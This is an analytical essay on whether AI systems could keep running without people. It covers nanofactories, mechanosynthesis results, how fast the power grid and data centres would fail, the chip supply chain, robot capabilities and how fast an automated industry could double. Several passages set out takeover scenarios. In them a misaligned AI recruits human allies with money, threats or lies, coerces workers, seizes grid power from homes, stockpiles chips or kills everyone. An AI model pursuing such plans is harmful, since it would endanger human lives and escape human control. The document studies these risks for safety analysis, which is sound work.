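The main difference between known replicators and the imagined ones is that known replicators specialise in what they eat. Gray goo would have to digest wood, leaves, flesh, shells and soil, keep itself supplied with every element it needed, and still copy itself faster than bacteria that live on sugar. Nobody has shown that this combination is impossible, but more than three billion years of evolution have produced specialised organisms rather than one that eats everything.

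### Factories instead of free-living machines

Drexler later changed his view of the danger. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in a journal article that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) calls the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction" and says he should have described a desktop factory, no more mobile than a printer, from the start. He still held that no physical law forbids runaway replication.

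A nanofactory could not run on wild biomass. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a proposed version that would take in simple molecules such as natural gas or propane. It would also need electricity and cooling, and losing any of the three would stop it.

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a list of five abilities that gray goo would need in one tiny package. It would have to move around, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its own instructions, break down random materials into usable ones, and build copies of itself from them. A factory also needs to be able to build from usable materials, but its builders can leave out the abilities to move and to break down random materials, and can keep the instructions elsewhere. According to *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply to Joy's essay, people who took the idea seriously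 in the 1980s soon found that such a replicator was harder to design than they had thought.

This argument is a convincing answer to Joy's scenario of a laboratory accident, because a desktop factory would not turn into a free-living replicator by mistake. It is less convincing against someone building a replicator deliberately. Freitas points out that a safe version of a technology does not prevent someone from building a dangerous one, and he called for a ban on free-living replicators.

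Drexler's argument about incentives also has a gap when applied to AI. He says nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering, because factories make products more efficiently. That is true of companies and probably most armies, but a misaligned AI of the kind Yudkowsky describes might seek growth for its own sake, or a weapon against people. Factories would still usually be a better way for it to grow, because a machine that has to carry its own digestive system, armour and instructions has less capacity left for building.

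### What anyone can build

Researchers once seriously disagreed about whether chemistry allows this kind of construction. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Rice University, argued against Drexler in a *Chemical & Engineering News* debate, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*. Smalley wrote that precise chemistry cannot be done "simply by mushing two molecular objects together" (quoted in *Wired article on Drexler*).

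Experiments in 2026 show that a machine can bond carbon to a chosen spot on a silicon surface in at least a few cases. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), which Freitas co-authored, reports work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. The team cooled a microscope to 4 kelvins (−269 °C) and held a flat silicon chip above molecules that each carried two carbon atoms. They brought the chip and a molecule closer in tiny steps until the carbon bonded to the chosen spot. When they pulled the two apart, the carbon stayed on the chip.

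They arranged nine of these pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in an X. They also placed one pair on top of another to make a chain of four atoms. Each type of step worked between 84 and 97 per cent of the time.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, describes removing atoms as well. The researchers' first tool gave the intended result on bare silicon only 40 to 60 per cent of the time, which limited planned sequences to about five steps. After they replaced one atom in the tool, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials. A hundred of those trials were at 77 kelvins, which is still −196 °C. They used the new tool to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

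These results answer Smalley's objection for a few reactions, but they are far from producing a replicator. Freitas's smallest machine has 70 million atoms, about four million times as many as the X. Placing them two at a time would take 35 million steps. A builder would need a failure rate of about one in 50 million to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. The present rate is between one in six and one in 33. Checking and repairing each step would make a higher failure rate acceptable, and Blue and colleagues have begun doing this by removing stray atoms.

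The experiments also depend heavily on outside help. Chemists make the tool molecules in advance, each one delivers a single pair of carbon atoms, and a cryogenic microscope far larger than the product does the positioning. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* (2026) notes that Drexler always accepted that molecular manufacturing would need many reactions, specialised tools, error correction and automation. The 2026 experiments demonstrate a few of the reactions and some of the tools, but not a machine that makes its own tools, let alone one that works in warm, wet, dirty surroundings and consumes wood.

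Bacteria show that a microscopic machine can copy itself using materials around it, and no known physical law forbids a tougher one that can use more kinds of material. But as of December 2026, nobody can build even a desktop version in a laboratory. Joy's 20-year forecast for an assembler ended in 2020 without one. The missed forecast is a poor guide to how long the remaining work would take if AI systems did most of the research, but they would still need laboratories and equipment that people now make and maintain.

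## Whether AI systems could keep themselves running without people

Existing AI systems need people to run power stations, deliver fuel and maintain chip plants. If everyone who does this work died at once, the AI systems would stop, most of them within days. How much this need protects people depends on how long it lasts.

### What would fail first

A data centre that loses grid power switches to batteries. These keep the computers running but not the cooling, and TechTarget warns that high-performance systems may stop working within seconds once they start to overheat. Batteries that last more than 15 to 30 minutes are therefore rarely worth buying, and diesel generators have to take over. Crump (2022) reports in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* that critical sites often store enough fuel for a day or two.

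After that, the site needs deliveries. A litre of diesel yields about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a 1 GW data centre would burn 6 million litres a day, enough to fill about 200 large road tankers. Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026) quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, as saying that such backup generators could produce 35 GW. American data centres use about 23 GW on average, so generators are plentiful, but they depend on refineries and drivers for their fuel.

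The grid might fail even before the diesel ran out. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una answers seriously, drawing on many months spent in power station control rooms. Operators at a coal plant have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Without them, Una guesses, blackouts would begin within four to six hours, and most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. Una wrote this soon after the blackout of August 2003, when coal supplied half of American electricity. It now supplies about a sixth, so these times are only a rough guide.

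Failures spread because supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. In Texas in February 2021, the frequency fell 1 per cent below normal for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, power plants would have begun disconnecting themselves to avoid damage. Operators prevented this by cutting off customers. Operators did not have the chance to do this in 2003, when 21 American power plants, nine of them nuclear, shut down within three minutes, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Loss of the Electric Power Grid*.

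All this assumes that nobody is in charge, but an AI might be. Operators already balance the grid largely through networked computers, and an AI with access to those computers could cut off homes and shops and keep the power for data centres. Una also estimated how long plants could last if operators had time to prepare. Those estimates fit this case better, although they assume operators who could also make repairs by hand.

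| Power source | With nobody in charge | With operators but no new supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | many plants stop within 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days, or over six months at reduced output |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days, until pipelines lose pressure | little or no gas on site, so about as long as the wells and pipelines work |
| Nuclear | a few days to a week | perhaps a year or more, until refuelling |
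| Hydroelectric | days or weeks | until an essential part fails |

A mistake that caused a total blackout would be hard to undo. The U.S. Department of Energy (2019) explains that power plants normally take electricity from the grid to run the pumps, fans and controls they need to start, so after a total blackout the first plants have to start without outside power. Crump describes how other failures would slow the recovery, since gas compressors without power can't supply the gas plants, and coal trains stop when their signals lose power. An AI would have to fix these problems while most of its own computers were off.

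If the power stayed on, worn-out parts would be the next problem. Pumps and fans fail often, and new transformers take a long time to arrive even with people making them. The research group AI Impacts puts the lifetime of AI processors at 5 to 7 years. Owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. Chips that a careful operator kept cool and clean might therefore last longer. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about half would still work after six and a half years and about an eighth after 20. Chips would probably outlast the other parts, but they are also the hardest to replace.

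### From quartz to processor

A chip begins as quartz, a mineral made of silicon and oxygen, and goes through steps that few companies can carry out at the quality AI hardware needs.

| Step | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Smelting | Furnaces heat quartz with carbon to make silicon about 99 per cent pure | Many firms, mostly in China |
| Purifying | Plants turn the silicon into a gas, distil it and deposit it as an extremely pure solid | A handful of firms at chip grade, such as Wacker and Hemlock |
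| Making wafers | A large crystal grows from molten silicon, and saws cut it into thin discs | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, both Japanese, make about half |
| Printing circuits | Extreme ultraviolet light projects the finest patterns onto the wafer | Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines |
| Building transistors | Hundreds of rounds of coating, etching and heating build up the circuit | TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the most advanced level |
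| Making memory | Factories stack memory chips on top of one another | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it |
| Packaging | Machines join the processor and memory on one base | TSMC does most of this for AI chips |

Even the crucibles that hold molten silicon are hard to replace, because they must be made of very pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane temporarily stopped those mines in 2024. ASML's printing machine is far more complicated. It fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, which makes the tin give off ultraviolet light. Lenses would absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors made by the German company Zeiss.

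*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that no company or country in this chain is self-sufficient. American chip designers need Asian factories, which need foreign equipment and materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that a factory cannot quickly switch to another supplier, because new materials and processes must first undergo long testing. Planners of industry on other worlds also leave making electronics until late. Clark describes a scheme for self-expanding factories on the Moon in which only the sixth generation of machines makes all its own electronics.

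Much of the knowledge involved is not written in any manual. AI Impacts says that engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Similar knowledge exists in less advanced industries. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions veteran chemical workers who can tell what is wrong with a machine from its noise and vibration.

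Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, Lee's opponent in the debate, argues that this might not stop an AI, because companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems on exactly these skills and a very capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. Lee's thought experiment is therefore most relevant to a sudden disaster in the near future, and much less relevant to an AI that had spent years running a chip plant alongside its engineers.

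### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

The AI Impacts essay responds to Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that losing a conflict with a powerful AI might look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. It argues that in a world like today's, an AI that did this would probably destroy itself as well, because it depends on people to run the power grid and make its chips.

This would deter only an AI that had long-term goals and understood its position. AI Impacts accepts the first condition, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. An AI that misjudged its position, for example by overestimating its skill at repairing power stations, could make a mistake that destroyed it and killed everyone.

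A patient AI could avoid the problem by waiting until robots could do the work. AI Impacts replies that the AI would first have to practise running a grid or a chip plant, and that people would notice this more easily than hidden intentions. That is true of secret practice, but companies may hand the work to AI themselves. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), a survey of factory robots, reports that Samsung, one of the three leading makers of advanced chips, plans to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030, with AI agents doing the foremen's job.

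An AI system could also keep people working. AI Impacts doubts that an AI could persuade or enslave everyone with the necessary skills, because these people are scattered across the world. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggests that it could start with a few human allies, recruited with money, threats, lies or sincere promises, who would rent land and servers in their own names. Most other workers might not need persuading. Miners and mechanics seldom know who ultimately buys what they produce, and they would probably keep working as long as they were paid and could buy food.

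An AI system could also stockpile spare processors. Keeping 100,000 processors running for 20 years would take about 200,000 spares if a tenth failed each year, a small share of the millions that factories now make annually. At a kilowatt each, the working chips would draw 100 MW. Solar panels averaging 20 watts per square metre of land, the figure used in the earlier comparison with crops, would need five square kilometres to supply this, plus large batteries for the night. If each AI worker used 100 watts, the site could run a million of them. A large company could easily afford this, but something would still have to clean the panels, replace the chips and repair the cooling.

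### A smaller chip industry

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that an AI running without people would not have to rebuild the present chip industry. Companies designed that industry to make chips cheaply in enormous numbers. An AI with plenty of time could use simpler machines with low output.

In Byrnes's example, everyone has died, and an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann runs on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. Panels last about 30 years, and robots can repair one another. Byrnes expects the growing population of AIs to learn to make chips eventually. He suggests that they could print circuits with electron-beam machines, which can draw finer lines than ASML's machines and are much easier to build.

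The drawback is speed, because an electron beam draws a circuit point by point. Covering a 30-centimetre wafer with points 10 nanometres wide takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ points. At 100 million points a second, one layer would take

7 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁸ = 7 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 80 days.

An ASML machine can print nearly 400,000 wafers in that time, so chip companies don't mass-produce chips with single beams. Byrnes accepts this and imagines huge warehouses with millions of beam machines, but a small AI population would need far fewer. If a processor has 20 layers this fine and 60 processors fit on a wafer, one beam could draw about 13 processors a year. About 750 beams could then replace the 10,000 chips that fail each year in the stockpile example, if none of the new chips were faulty.

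This makes printing look manageable, but it leaves out purifying, coating and etching, each of which needs its own chemicals and machines. The chip industry of the 1960s was tiny by today's standards, which is some evidence that a small one could work, but its chips had dozens of transistors, while a modern AI processor has more than 100 billion. Nobody has shown how small a chip industry could be and still make something useful for AI.

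Critics reply that the AI would never get that far, because its power would fail within days or weeks. This is a strong objection to an AI that runs in ordinary data centres on grid power, but it doesn't work against Byrnes's example, which includes solar panels for this reason. His opponent in that discussion later accepted that such an AI could slowly rebuild its supply chains. Home solar systems usually switch off when the grid fails, so the robots would have to rewire them first. This is a modest job for a skilled electrician, but it is less clear whether a robot could do it.

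### What robots can do in late 2026

Machines already do a lot of industrial work, mostly in places that people have set up for them. About five million industrial robots were in use in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, and most repeat the same movements behind a fence. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and ore trains from a control centre about 1,500 kilometres away, but mechanics at the mines still change the tyres and repair the engines.

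Automated inspection is more advanced than automated repair. Vedomosti reports that robot dogs at Hyundai's factories check equipment and look for oil leaks and fallen parts. Finding a leak is much easier than reaching behind a machine and replacing a seal. Hyundai had the money to design its showcase factory in Singapore for automation, but robots do only about half of all tasks there.

Humanoid robots could in principle do the rest, because they fit into places built for people. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites estimates that makers shipped almost 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026 and that about 30 per cent of these went into real-world work. In The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*, the head of a large training centre in Beijing says that fewer than 5 per cent of those shipped in China can do practical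 tasks on a production line. The two figures measure different things, since real-world work also includes jobs such as greeting visitors. The head of the centre also has an interest in stressing the need for more training.

On a single repetitive task, the best robots now come close to people or beat them. In a contest in May, described by Vedomosti, a robot from the American company Figure placed 12,732 parcels on a conveyor in ten hours, while a human who took breaks placed 12,924. The Chinese robot G2 carried out 64,828 operations over 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99 per cent. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a G2 cut the time for tapping a hole in a seat-belt part from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9.

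Many other robots are much slower than people. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that robots in a bearing factory take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. It also estimates that humanoids are at least eight years away from welding and wiring in car plants. A manager at Aitu, which makes sewing robots, told Xinhua that its humanoids can do individual steps well but cannot run a whole production process without people.

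Robots have the most trouble with small changes in their surroundings. Vedomosti, citing Reuters, describes a robot that had learned a job at one workstation but failed at the next, where the equipment, layout and lighting were slightly different. At a training centre in southern China, a novice trainer may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement from a robot, and an experienced one about 50, according to Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). For AI systems running without people, trouble with unfamiliar conditions matters more than slowness. A slow robot can work all night, but repair work consists largely of situations that robots haven't been trained for.

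Robots are also getting better at physical tasks. In September, Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes they had never been trained in, doing jobs such as folding towels and making beds. A version that had not learned from recordings of human behaviour completed 9 per cent. A 56 per cent success rate is far too low for maintaining a power station, but the gap between the two versions suggests that better training can still improve robots a lot without new hardware.

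The robots also need maintenance, and if they could repair a data centre but not one another, the data centre would still eventually fail. McKinsey, a consultancy, estimates that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to Vedomosti. During a trial at a BMW plant, an earlier Figure robot tended to overheat, and its tightly packed forearms were hard to repair.

### How soon AI could do without people

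*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a test for when this dependence ends. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips and robots, and the industry that makes and powers them. Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten. The test depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A brilliant AI would fail it if human crews still ran all the power plants and there were too few robots to replace them.

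Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. The two agree on quite a lot, including that the number, cost and skill of humanoid robots will be important evidence, and disagree mainly on more specific points.

One disagreement is about whether robots are held back more by their hardware or their control software. Cotra thinks control software is the bigger obstacle, in which case better AI would make many existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the hardware also falls short, especially the hands, which need to sense touch and apply the right force. The results from unfamiliar homes favour Cotra to some extent, since only the training data differed, but folding towels doesn't test a robot's hands much.

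They also disagree about durability. Lee argues that a robot isn't economical if it wears out an elbow motor every week, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal after small injuries. For six years he has watched a company's pavement delivery robots work well without becoming common, perhaps because of the cost of repairs. Cotra expects a fast-growing industry to overcome such problems as it gains experience. Lee's argument is stronger as a forecast of what companies will buy than as a limit on AI survival. He concedes that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could keep replacing robots that broke every week.

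Lee and Cotra disagree most sharply about the last few per cent of the work. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with people doing the rest because that is cheaper than building a robot for it. The remaining tasks would be spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there when a machine jams. He therefore thinks that an AI civilisation would need millions of people or more, even after heavy automation. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned to write essays and computer code at about the same time.

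A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, makes the threshold easier to judge by calling an industry "adequate" when machines alone can produce anything, however slowly. Today's farm machinery doesn't meet this standard because it would stand idle without people. Lee's question about when robots become cheaper than people concerns a much later stage. An AI with a stockpile of chips and panels might survive using machines that no company would buy, so it could become self-sufficient before then.

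Cotra also thinks very capable AI might keep itself running without humanoid robots, by inventing small self-copying machines based on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but expects it to take decades. The timing would depend mostly on how much AI could speed up the research.

### How dependence on people changes the danger

An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would very probably shut down soon afterwards, so a sudden extinction that leaves a thriving machine civilisation is not realistic in the near future. An AI that took over but kept people alive and working would avoid this problem. Cotra notes that AI systems might control the world while still relying on people for physical tasks. This could still be bad for people, since the AI would have a reason to protect its technicians but not necessarily anyone else.

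Cotra guesses that AI systems depend on tens of millions of people today. While they need that many, workers could stop them by refusing to cooperate, though the workers would also suffer greatly. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps find enough volunteers or coerce enough prisoners, and strikes by everyone else would make little difference.

Companies are already trying to reduce that number for commercial reasons. No physical law requires a person to turn a spanner or refuel a reactor, so this protection would weaken as robots learned such work. How long it lasts depends partly on how quickly factories could produce capable robots once the designs existed. Denain and Rivière (2026) try to estimate this in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

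## How fast an automated industry could double

Robot production currently doubles about every three years, averaged over the five kinds of robot that Denain and Rivière studied for Epoch AI. Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a very small base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than work.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
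| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If robots became able to do most manual work, demand for them would soar and factories would expand faster. Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand to estimate how much faster. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Growth on the scale of the most comparable cases would cut the doubling time for robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones to between 10 and 16 months. Industries that start from almost nothing can take longer. The wartime United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry, even with massive government funding.

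A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year, so each type would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went into a humanoid. That is about 30 times as many humanoids as were made in 2025, and the limit would rise as suppliers expanded. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

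These estimates assume that people run the factories. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build more robots, which could make growth much faster.

### Factories that build factories

According to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, but the extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and the number of workers grows far more slowly. Robots that could do nearly all the work would remove this limit.

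In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Binder calculates how fast an automated industry could grow. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, coming within a couple of percentage points. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system can expand.

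An imaginary economy with two industries, steelworks and workshops, shows how the calculation works. Both use the same kind of machine, which needs no human workers. In a steelworks, one machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. In a workshop, one machine builds four new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

Suppose that of 100 machines, 80 make steel and 20 build more machines. The steelworks produce 800 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the 80 machines that the workshops can build. Ten of these replace worn-out machines and 70 are additions, so the stock grows by 0.7 a year and doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.7, or about one year. Any other split gives slower growth. With 50 machines in each industry, there would be enough steel for only 50 new machines, a net gain of 40, and three-quarters of the workshops' capacity would be idle.

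Algebra gives the same answer without trying different splits. If *s* is the steel made per year, *m* the number of machines built per year and *g* the growth rate, then *s* = 10*m*, because all the steel goes into machines. The steelworks need *s*/10 machines and the workshops need *m*/4. New machines have to cover both wear and growth:

*m* = (0.1 + *g*)(*s*/10 + *m*/4).

Replacing *s* with 10*m* gives 1 = 1.25(0.1 + *g*), so *g* = 0.7.

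Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries, which he writes as

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists every industry's output. The table *A* gives the goods each industry uses up per unit of output, *D* gives the equipment it must replace each year, and *B* gives the equipment it must own. The solution gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it.

### Results for American industry

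Binder finds that the economy could double in 1.1 years if labour were free and factories kept their present hours. He then adds costs one at a time. The table shows his growth rates as doubling times in months.

| Costs included | Present hours | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing added | 15 | 11 | 7 |
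| Costlier mining and fuel added | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays added | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption added | 36 | 26 | 15 |

He expects robot factories to operate somewhere between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of 9 to 14 months if all output goes into growth. The last row uses one economic model of how much people would choose to consume. Consumption strongly affects the doubling time. In the two-industry example, if people took 40 of the 80 new machines for their own use, the net gain would fall from 70 to 30, and doubling would take 2.3 years.

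The cost of robots and computing has little effect on the doubling time because they make up a small share of output. In the fastest-growing mix, robot makers account for 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent, while machinery makers' share grows from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. Binder assumes that a 30,000-dollar robot replaces about four full-time workers by working round the clock, although present humanoids need frequent recharging. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 18 months. Robots that couldn't do some of the essential jobs would be a much bigger problem.

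Similar calculations for 16 rich countries, including the United States, give an average doubling time of 1.3 years with free labour, so the result isn't peculiar to American industry. This growth rate is an upper bound for present production methods, because Binder assumes full automation and an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. He calls it a lower bound if AI also improves the technology.

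### Running out of oil

In Binder's model, poorer metal ores barely slow growth, but oil would run short after roughly a fourfold expansion. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and about 1,500 billion remain. Binder estimates that building the world's present stock of factories, machines and buildings took 500 billion barrels, so building three more stocks of the same size would use all the remaining oil.

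Even that is optimistic, because vehicles and industrial processes would burn more oil during construction. Binder puts the total at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels for the first doubling. If each further stock took as much, oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size. Natural gas could last until the economy was 8 to 10 times its present size. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

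Replacing fossil fuels with electricity slows growth because solar and nuclear plants need more equipment per unit of energy. With round-the-clock work and costs projected for 2030, Binder's figures imply doubling times of about 17 months for nuclear power and 18 months for solar power with four hours of battery storage, compared with 11 months for today's fuels. In the comments on Part 1, a reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

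These figures also leave out construction delays, which would bring both to roughly 20 months. The range of 9 to 14 months accounts only for equipment costs doubling in mining and fuel extraction, so it fits an economy that still runs largely on fossil fuels better than one that has had to replace them.

### The first few years

An economy could not start growing at the maximum rate, because at first it would have the wrong mix of industries. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026) follows the transition in 71 groups of American industries, starting when machines can do all the work. It keeps people's consumption at its present level and measures progress by energy production, because that is the slowest essential industry to expand.

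With present working hours, energy production takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Working round the clock cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it back to about four. Production of machinery and metal can double within months because the United States now makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

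Reinvesting less output lengthens the transition, but not enormously. If half of output went into growth and construction delays averaged six months, energy production would double in 4.3 years. With 30 per cent reinvested and one-year delays, doubling would take 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent would not help, because the industries that make machines and buildings couldn't expand any faster.

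Binder also tested whether scrapping or converting existing buildings and machines would speed up the transition. He found it would save a few months at most, because most of them are either already making things people need or, like houses, unsuitable for industry. But an AI that didn't care about people could take more. Homes use over a third of American electricity, and an AI that cut them off could run factories on that power immediately. Binder assumes consumption never falls, so he doesn't estimate how much time this would save.

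### Ways to grow faster

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026) estimates how much faster industry could grow using methods that already exist or that factories used in the past. Its central estimate is that industry could double every four to eight months.

He is most confident about getting rid of things that firms need only because they employ people, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This alone would bring the doubling time to about nine months. He also expects AI to bring average factories closer to the standard of the best ones.

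Cheaper, less durable equipment would also shorten the doubling time. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. The machine would be a negligible part of the equipment stock for most of that time, so it would be better to build a cheaper one that wore out sooner. It is unclear how far engineers could reduce cost by giving up durability. Binder's limits for each type of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, and he says no measurements support them.

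Older production methods might also shorten the doubling time. Since 1947, American firms have replaced workers with machinery, which has more than halved the maximum rate at which the economy could reproduce itself. In Binder's example, a 1947 steel mill employs 50 workers to a modern mill's five, but the older mill needs far less machinery per tonne of steel. If robots made labour cheap, the older mill would be the better choice. Binder let his model choose the best method for each of 97 products from five different years. Combined with most of the other changes, this gave a doubling time of about five months.

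Construction delays limit what such improvements can achieve. Suppose a stock of equipment produces 70 per cent of its own value in new equipment each year, but the new equipment takes six months to start working. The growth rate then satisfies

*g* = 0.7 × e<sup>−0.5*g*</sup>,

which gives 0.54, or a doubling time of about 16 months instead of 12. Making the equipment ten times as productive would raise *g* only to about 2.3, a little over four times as much.

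Binder's shortest delays also leave out all the time now spent on permits and other regulation, and his fastest rates depend on fossil fuels. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* (2026), he finds that switching to today's solar panels would lengthen one seven-month doubling time to 17 months. Even at five months per doubling, the thirteen doublings from today's energy use to the level of incoming sunlight would take more than five years.

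### From better-managed workers to tiny machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides the expansion into three stages, the first of which begins before robots can do all the work.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI can watch their work and give them instructions in real time. Forethought estimates that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output about tenfold.

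That estimate is probably too high for physical output. Part of the best firms' advantage may come from having better workers, in which case the estimate counts that part twice. Tenfold output would also require much more steel and electricity, which good instructions alone can't provide. Binder's work suggests that doubling the electricity supply would take several years even with full automation.

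In the second stage, robots and automated factories make more of themselves, doubling about once a year at first. Forethought reaches this figure in two ways. The first uses data on American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. This suggests a doubling time of about two years, which better management by AI could shorten to a year or less. The second compares a humanoid robot's cost with the value of its work. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months, but allowing for new factories and cheaper AI labour raises the estimate to about a year.

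The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because Forethought credits him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Forethought also puts less weight on the robot method.

Forethought expects growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. If costs fell as they have in the economy as a whole, the number of robots would have to double three times for the growth rate to double. For the doubling time to fall from a year to a week, the number of robots would have to double about 17 times, from today's five million industrial robots to about 650 billion. At the one kilowatt each that Binder assumes, they would draw 650 TW, more than 30 times the world's present energy use. Daily doublings would require more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth, unless the robots used far less energy or costs fell faster.

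The third stage is nanotechnology. Smaller machines can work faster, and an engineer commenting on Part 3 estimated that making everything five times smaller would cut the doubling time to about five weeks. Forethought compares such machines with animals that have brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought concludes that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. But flies and rats eat food made by other organisms, whereas an industry has to produce its own materials and power.

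### Objections

Many economists think the tasks machines can't yet do will hold back growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. Automation accounts for about half of past growth in their model, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026). But they project that output will be only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, as reported in Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026).

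Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) traces this slow growth mainly to an elasticity of 0.2, which measures how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Suppose all tasks are equally important, and machines did 95 per cent of them in unlimited amounts while the amount of work on the other 5 per cent stayed the same. Under the standard formula, output would only about double, since 0.05<sup>−1/4</sup> is 2.1.

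Binder replies that people whose jobs had disappeared could move to the remaining tasks, so the amount of work done on those tasks could increase. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is a good reply for an economy in which people cooperate and can learn the remaining jobs, but it doesn't help an AI that has killed the workers or turned them against it.

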